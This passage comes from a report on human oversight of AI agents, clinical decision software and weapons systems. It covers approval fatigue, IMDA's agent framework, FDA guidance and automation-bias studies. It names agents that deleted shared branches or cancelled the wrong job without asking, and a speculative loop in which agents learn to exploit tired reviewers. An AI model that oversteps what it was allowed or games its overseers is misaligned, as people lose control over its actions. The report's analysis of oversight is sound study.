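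On agents, the paper relies heavily on users' own accounts and on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Some of the interviews are suggestive, but the researchers spoke to each person only once, so they couldn't observe anyone's skill declining. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This doesn't show a loss of skill, because the developer had no earlier ability to review Go.

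The conclusion that overseeing agents causes a lasting decline is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. The feedback loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite evidence that people prefer AI models that flatter them, but no evidence that any agent has learned to exploit tired reviewers.

Something similar can happen without any training. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on the user's past decisions. In one test, a simulated user who approved 95% of requests got fewer check-ins on low-risk plans, although changes to security-sensitive files still required approval. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of requests. If much of that is due to fatigue, an agent like this will ask less often because users have stopped reading its requests.

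The harm might come from overseeing the agent or from no longer doing the work. A developer who hands over all the coding does both at once, but one who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon might keep both skills. The paper recommends something like this, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. If such measures work, "oversight degrades the overseer" is too strong, and the problem is how people organize the work. A direct test would follow developers for a year, with some regularly coding without AI, and compare how many planted errors each group caught at the start and the end.

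Overseers may also lose interest without losing skill. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students over three months. The tutors found the reviewing repetitive and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. A redesigned screen made the work more stimulating, but they still doubted that it mattered. People who see no result from their work have little reason to do it carefully, though the study was small and didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught.

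Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorize. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Anthropic's figures show that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, but not whether they get better at catching serious mistakes.

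### Fewer and better-placed requests

An obvious response to approval fatigue is to request approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, based on nearly a million actions through its public interface. If that share held in a session of 500 actions, the user would get four requests instead of 500 and could spend several minutes on each. Dangerous actions would also make up a larger share of the requests, which should make people better at spotting them.

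It is hard to know which four. Anthropic had its own AI model judge each action without seeing the rest of the task, and the model may have missed some irreversible ones. A rule that looks for the word "delete" won't catch a deployment tool that overwrites source code. Whether an action is reversible also depends on things outside the command, such as whether a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should show whether the user could recover from the action. This would help with requests that reach the user, but not with actions that a rule has wrongly classed as safe.

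Asking for approval of a whole plan takes advantage of people's greater willingness to reject plans. It works less well if the agent later departs from the plan. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and one said they didn't care what happened in between.

An agent can also decide when to stop and ask the user. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic admits that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Baumann and colleagues studied several agents and found that they rarely stop to ask.

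Even a well-behaved agent can ask for clarification only when it recognizes that it is uncertain. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The agent tried to delete the matching branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Both agents went ahead without asking, so a rule about deleting shared work would have been more reliable than the agents' sense of their own uncertainty.

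Other software can check every action an agent takes without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of the planted commands, but it may miss the same problems that the agent misses.

Approval rules and the agent's own questions work better together than alone. A rule can require approval for irreversible actions that someone thought of in advance, and the agent's questions may catch some of the rest. Neither gives much protection when the agent is confidently wrong in a way nobody expected. In that case, the user depends on the limits set before the session and on being able to undo the damage.

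### Singapore's guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put many of these ideas into official guidance in January 2026, when it released a framework for AI agents. The country's digital ministry described the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). A revised version followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

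IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database, or after failures. At the fourth, the person observes the agent, perhaps only by auditing its actions later.

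The more useful part tells organizations which actions should require approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

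The grid in Singapore's earlier framework helps an organization choose how closely to involve people in a decision. This list goes further by naming particular actions that need approval, including irreversible ones, so a company can't satisfy it just by saying that a whole product has a human in the loop.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organization can require the supervisor to give a written reason before approving or rejecting. If the supervisor can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. This matters for agents that work overnight, which would otherwise act without approval when no supervisor is available.

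The framework also recommends tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that people are approving without thinking, but, as with the 97%, it may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If a company rewards staff for overriding more often, they will probably do so whether or not they read the requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this, and add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Counting how many planted errors people catch would be a better measure, because the company knows which requests are wrong.

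One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. It also displays plain-language explanations of complex commands, such as a note that a database backup will leave the original data unchanged.

Permission to edit files lasts for one session, whereas permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. This seems backwards for powerful commands, because developers can usually restore an edited file from an earlier version. Tencent partly compensates by asking again when a permitted command looks suspicious. For example, if someone has allowed the agent to download a web page, adding an instruction that writes an unexpected file can trigger a new request.

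### Agents that shop and send email

Approval requests may work better for shopping than for coding, because most people can judge a purchase. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. CBS News reports that they can schedule meetings and arrange travel, among other tasks (*Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Fortune (2026) reports that they can also send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

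On November 13, OpenAI added a payment service, at first only for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. According to Steele (2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*), the agent can prepare a purchase, but the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent uses a payment token instead of the card details.

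This puts the user in the loop for payments, and "Two tickets to Lisbon, $840" is much easier to check than a line of code. The scan proves that the right person approved the purchase, which protects against a thief with the user's phone, but that person can still miss that the tickets are for the wrong month.

People will probably pay attention to the scan if their agent buys something once a week. If it buys groceries, bus tickets and printer ink every day, they may scan as automatically as they do to unlock their phones. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more purchasing over time. It would be sensible to let small, refundable purchases through without a scan, under a spending cap, and require one for the rest.

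Email is harder to divide this way because messages have no price. A two-line message can accept a job or reveal a diagnosis, and the sender generally can't take it back. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, along with making payments. But a person who must approve every routine message will soon stop reading them. A rule could require approval only for messages that have attachments or go to new recipients, but it would miss a harmful reply to an existing contact.

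Whether the user is in the loop also depends on how the assistant is set up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip. One group allowed or refused each action. For a second group, the assistant handled whatever it judged to fit the request and asked when unsure. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. The actions were the same for everyone, but the first group was in the loop all day, the second only when the assistant chose to ask, and the third only when their rules required it to ask.

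The AI Agent Index found that users of two of the five browser agents it examined couldn't easily intervene or steer the agent after sending a request until it had finished. A user who sees such an agent enter the wrong address may have to wait until it finishes the task to correct the mistake.

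## Advice that a clinician accepts or rejects

A doctor who gets advice from software can also question and examine the patient, which usually provides evidence that a developer approving an AI agent's command lacks. An approval step should therefore work better for the doctor. American law exempts some medical software from regulation partly because a clinician can check its advice before acting on it.

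### From an alert to an order

Suppose a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, to a patient whose latest blood test showed low potassium. Low potassium makes digoxin more likely to cause a dangerous heart rhythm. When the doctor enters the prescription in the electronic health record, the software compares it with the test result and displays a warning. The doctor can cancel the prescription, treat the potassium first, or override the warning. Some systems require the doctor to choose a reason from a list before overriding. The prescription becomes an order when the doctor signs it. After that, a pharmacist may question it, and a nurse can withhold the dose.

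Some clinical software warns against an action the doctor has proposed, while other software makes suggestions, such as a diagnosis, that the doctor accepts or rejects. The doctor is in the loop in both cases, but can still dismiss a correct warning or follow a wrong suggestion. Reducing one error can increase the other, since a doctor who learns to distrust the software will probably also ignore more of its good advice.

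The way the advice is displayed also matters. An icon at the edge of the screen is easy to miss. A pop-up that the doctor has to close is a soft block, like the warnings that Citigroup's trader clicked through, and it takes a few seconds of attention whether or not the advice is right.

### The legal test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

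- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

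The last condition makes the exemption depend on a human check. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language which patient data the software needs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and what information is missing for the particular patient. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it shows which guideline it follows and how the patient fits the criteria. A program that ranks depression treatments fails if it omits the full studies behind the ranking and doesn't identify which ones best match the patient.

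Software for urgent decisions also counts as a device, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore avoid FDA oversight, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. Nor can an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Chemical plants similarly don't count an operator as a safeguard if the operator lacks the time to diagnose the fault.

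The FDA loosened one part of the test in January 2026. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In that case, a program can now recommend one antibiotic instead of a list. This may make the doctor's check a little weaker, since a list shows the doctor alternatives.

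Lawyers disagree about how much changed. The law firm Cooley calls the updates incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment.

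The larger weakness predates the revision. The fourth condition requires only that the developer intend the software to let clinicians review the reasons for its advice, and they may never do so. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but its recommendations don't include showing that clinicians reject wrong advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues tested this with mammograms in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, they asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on the standard BI-RADS scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

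| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table overstates the harm somewhat, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong twelve times in forty. But a better product wouldn't necessarily make radiologists more careful, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

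Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune.

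Language models give reasons as well as answers, which might make their mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

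Doctors who got sound advice in all six cases scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got planted errors in three of the six scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The training course may have helped, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained group.

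*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied advice that came with sources. Forty-six doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

| When doctor and model disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
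|---|---|---|
| Doctor adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Whether supporting sources help overall depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. Suppose that one of them is right in every disagreement. A supporting source then adds 43 correct answers per hundred cases in which the model is right, and removes 57 per hundred in which the doctor is right. The gains and losses are equal when the model is right in 57% of disagreements. If the model is right more often than that, doctors do better on average by trusting the sources, although they catch far fewer of the model's mistakes.

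The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a wrong answer that has a plausible source behind it may simply be harder to recognize as wrong. But the pattern raises doubts about a law that relies on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation. These doctors had looked at the basis, and they were more likely to accept a mistake when the basis seemed sound. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, who found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. The FDA asks for more than a citation or a highlighted image, including details of how developers tested the software. All of this information together might work better, though it would take longer to read.

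### Ignoring right advice

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies of how clinicians respond to drug warnings and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A high override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a developer's 97% approval rate. It may come from careless doctors or from software that keeps warning about a drug combination the patient has taken safely for years.

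The sepsis model made by Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records in the United States, shows that warnings can be poor. It calculates a score from the patient's record, and hospitals choose the score at which staff get an alert. Epic had reported that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model could tell which was which 76% to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) put the figure at 63%, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

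At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 of these stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, about two-thirds. Of the 843 it caught, clinicians had been slow to give antibiotics in only 183, so at most one flagged stay in 38 gave them useful information they had not already acted on. It would be reasonable for a nurse to learn from experience to ignore this alert, but that nurse would sometimes ignore a patient who needed help.

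Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases of sepsis. The medical news outlet STAT reported that in 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Another Michigan study suggests why the original model added so little. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Guessing would give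 50%. Much of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from records of what clinicians did once they suspected an infection, which would make its warnings a poor independent check on their judgment.

### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work for mistakes. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, AI Consult. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes so far and responds in about three seconds. A green checkmark means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. A red pop-up warns of a possible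 safety problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged.

This is nearly the reverse of having a person on the loop, because the clinician acts by default and the software monitors. However, the software can only interrupt the clinician, not veto a decision.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Those clinicians also spent longer with each patient, a median of 16 minutes compared with 13. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

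The alerts had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For the other half of its clinicians, the software ran without showing its alerts, so Penda could count the ones they would have seen. Early in the rollout, the share was 35–40% in both groups. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

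One infant died during that early period, after the software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because they did not yet display reliably and Penda was not recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Another patient, a young adult with chest pain, died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the tool, although the silent version had also raised several red alerts about that patient.

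*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

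The trial found no clear benefit to patients, though it did find that written notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better. It may have been too small to detect a benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician called Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral for a child's heart problem and says the child would otherwise have gone home. Such cases are rare in primary care, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

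Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases. This may be partly because the trial, unlike the earlier rollout, added no incentives to follow the alerts.

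In the 2025 study, doctors found treatment errors in about a third of the visits for which the software's final verdict on treatment was green, half the rate for visits left in red. The colors were therefore informative, but a clinician who treated every green checkmark as approval would miss many errors. The doctors also disagreed fairly often about what counted as an error.

### Software that decides how many doctors look

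In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 106,000 women. For half of the women, an AI assessment of each scan determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

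In a breast-screening trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and which are diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the highest plausible figure was 18% higher. An earlier analysis had found that AI cut reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

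A radiologist read every scan, so a person was in the loop for each patient. But nobody approved the AI's decision to skip the second reader, and that decision can matter more than anything on the screen. If the AI wrongly gives a low score to a scan with cancer, no second radiologist reads it, and the first probably gets no mark pointing to the tumor.

Sorting the scans could also change how people read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their standards when a list contains more cancers than usual. The reverse may happen with a list of low-risk scans, where cancers are rarer than in ordinary screening. The trial suggests the gains outweighed these risks on average. It is stronger evidence than a reader study because it tested the whole arrangement on real patients, but it doesn't show that the same software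 would work as well with other scanners or in another population.

### Whether clinicians keep their skills

A clinician can catch the software's mistakes only if they can still do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of declining skill at four Polish centers where doctors had started using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

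Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. If lost skill explains the difference, the doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

Critics doubt that explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also thought it unlikely that such experienced doctors would lose skill within three months. The study was observational, so the patients before and after AI arrived may also have differed. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. Since AI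 usually helps to find adenomas, something besides skill had probably changed. The result justifies a randomized study but is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

Clinicians at Penda may have improved. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% among those who saw the alerts, while it stayed at 45–50% among the rest. AI Consult may teach clinicians more than the colonoscopy software does, because it comments on work they have already done, whereas the colonoscopy software points to growths while the doctor is still looking. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o is less likely to flag. Ratings of the records by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that such adaptation may explain the gap.

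### When a required decision works as a check

Clinicians contribute most to the decision when they have evidence that the software lacks. A doctor who gets an allergy warning can ask the patient about it, but has no comparable way to check a risk score calculated from dozens of variables. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A required signature has the same legal form in both cases, but it protects patients much less when the advice is a risk score.

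A common suggestion is to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should at least preserve a record of their independent judgment, but it may not change average accuracy much. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and doctors working with the AI did not automatically beat the AI alone. This fits the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which a person and an AI together were often less accurate than the better of the two alone.

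The advice also has to arrive before the clinician has committed to a plan. Penda first tried checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Clinicians could change the plan at either point, but they were more willing to do so when Penda moved the check a few minutes earlier.

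Checking each recommendation, even carefully, is poorly suited to catching an error that the software repeats. Most clinical mistakes harm one patient at a time, and a doctor who misunderstands a dose might treat ten patients wrongly before a colleague notices. If a faulty program recommends the wrong dose for ten patients a day at each of 200 hospitals, it makes 2,000 wrong recommendations a day. If clinicians reject 60% of them, they still accept 800 a day, or 5,600 a week.

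Each of those clinicians may see only one or two of the cases, so a doctor who corrects the dose has little reason to suspect that hundreds of others are facing the same error. A hospital can find some faults by testing the software on its own past patients before using it, as the Michigan researchers' comparison did for sepsis. It also needs to collect clinicians' reasons for rejecting advice and share them with the supplier and other hospitals. Otherwise, the program will keep recommending the same dose elsewhere after a doctor has corrected it for one patient.

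## Approving targets and supervising weapons

A doctor who doubts a computer's advice can examine the patient, but an air-defense crew usually can't see the aircraft it is about to shoot at. An officer approving targets for an air campaign may likewise know a building only from a database entry and a satellite image. The crew and the officer have the authority to prevent an attack, but they depend on machines and distant colleagues for nearly everything they know about the target.

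### From detection to firing

An air-defense radar first detects an object and follows it long enough to establish a track, a record of its position, speed and direction. Software then classifies the track. A fast, steep descent suggests a ballistic missile, while a level course at 800 kilometers an hour suggests an aircraft. In a check called identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also transmits a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken or it may be an airliner, which doesn't carry the military codes. Finally, the software estimates where the object is heading, ranks the threats and assigns interceptors.

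In manual mode the system fires only when an operator orders it to, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these management by consent and management by exception. They also describe the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main air-defense missile system. One officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile.

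If an operator hesitates, an enemy missile gets through in manual mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat, which could be a friendly aircraft.

The time available depends mostly on the missile's speed and the distance at which the radar detects it. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon, 28 kilometers away, and an interceptor has to hit it at least 5 kilometers from the ship. The software needs 10 seconds to classify the track, and the interceptor needs 6 seconds to reach that distance.

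| Missile's speed | Time to cover the 23 kilometers | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 meters a second | 77 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 1,000 meters a second | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

A drilled crew should be much faster than the operator in the earlier veto example, whose median response time was 60 seconds. If the crew's median is 10 seconds, with the same relative spread, it will decide in time against about 99% of the slower missiles but only about a third of the faster ones.

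*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a law article on autonomous weapons, classifies the Patriot, Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Aegis system as human-supervised. That supervision may not add much when the supervisor has seven seconds to act.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

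Moscow never published an inquiry, so the story rests largely on interviews with Petrov and his former commander. Petrov had a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real. The computer rated it as highly reliable, but he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the system was new and had flaws. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence because the missiles would still have been below their horizon. He later said he had been only about half sure.

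Petrov's job was to judge the satellites' warning and report it to people who would advise the Soviet leadership. He could not launch a missile or veto a launch. If he had said nothing, the warning would have stood until the radars could check it. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders would have retaliated against five missiles without radar confirmation, so it is hard to know whether he prevented a nuclear war, as people often say.

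His reasoning would also have failed in a different false alarm. On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian air-defense command, displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. An officer who dismissed only warnings of small attacks would have believed this one. The Americans checked their satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

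### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, and about seven minutes after takeoff the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

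The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recorded data that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But one operator had reported a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still set to listen to the airport, where a military aircraft was on the ground. Other crew members had said the plane was descending toward the ship.

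Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large displays in front of him did not show altitude, which the crew had to read from a smaller screen. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to unknowingly distort the data.

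If Rogers had done nothing, the airliner would have flown past, but he had reason to fear inaction. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark also had a person in the loop. Its Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode, and the crew never fired at the missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23, 2003, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three people in total. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

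A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, which had not answered the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The Army had trained the crew to recognize generic threats, not to identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The F/A-18 case appears to have been different. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to a ready state. The order was meant as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. Both systems killed friendly aviators, though by this account the first crew was in the loop and the second was on the loop.

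The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated how the Patriot performed in the war. It judged the missile defense a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. But it found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

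There were so many friendly flights that software mistaking just one in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two false targets. This is the problem of rare errors again, but real missiles were rare too, so a few errors could make up a large share of the targets. The batteries fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so an operator who trusted software that was right about almost every flight would still have been wrong about 18% of the targets.

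The board also found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air-defense systems did not reliably share information, and a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended fixing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

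More human control would not have helped much without the training to use it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. The CNAS (2017) report on the shootdowns attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures. People can also make this kind of mistake without a Patriot system. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

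### Approving names in Gaza

The Patriot's operators had to judge objects moving toward them, whereas an officer approving a planned strike can often wait for better information. That should make approval easier, but an officer with a long list of proposed targets may spend very little time on each.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. The system reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking whether the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

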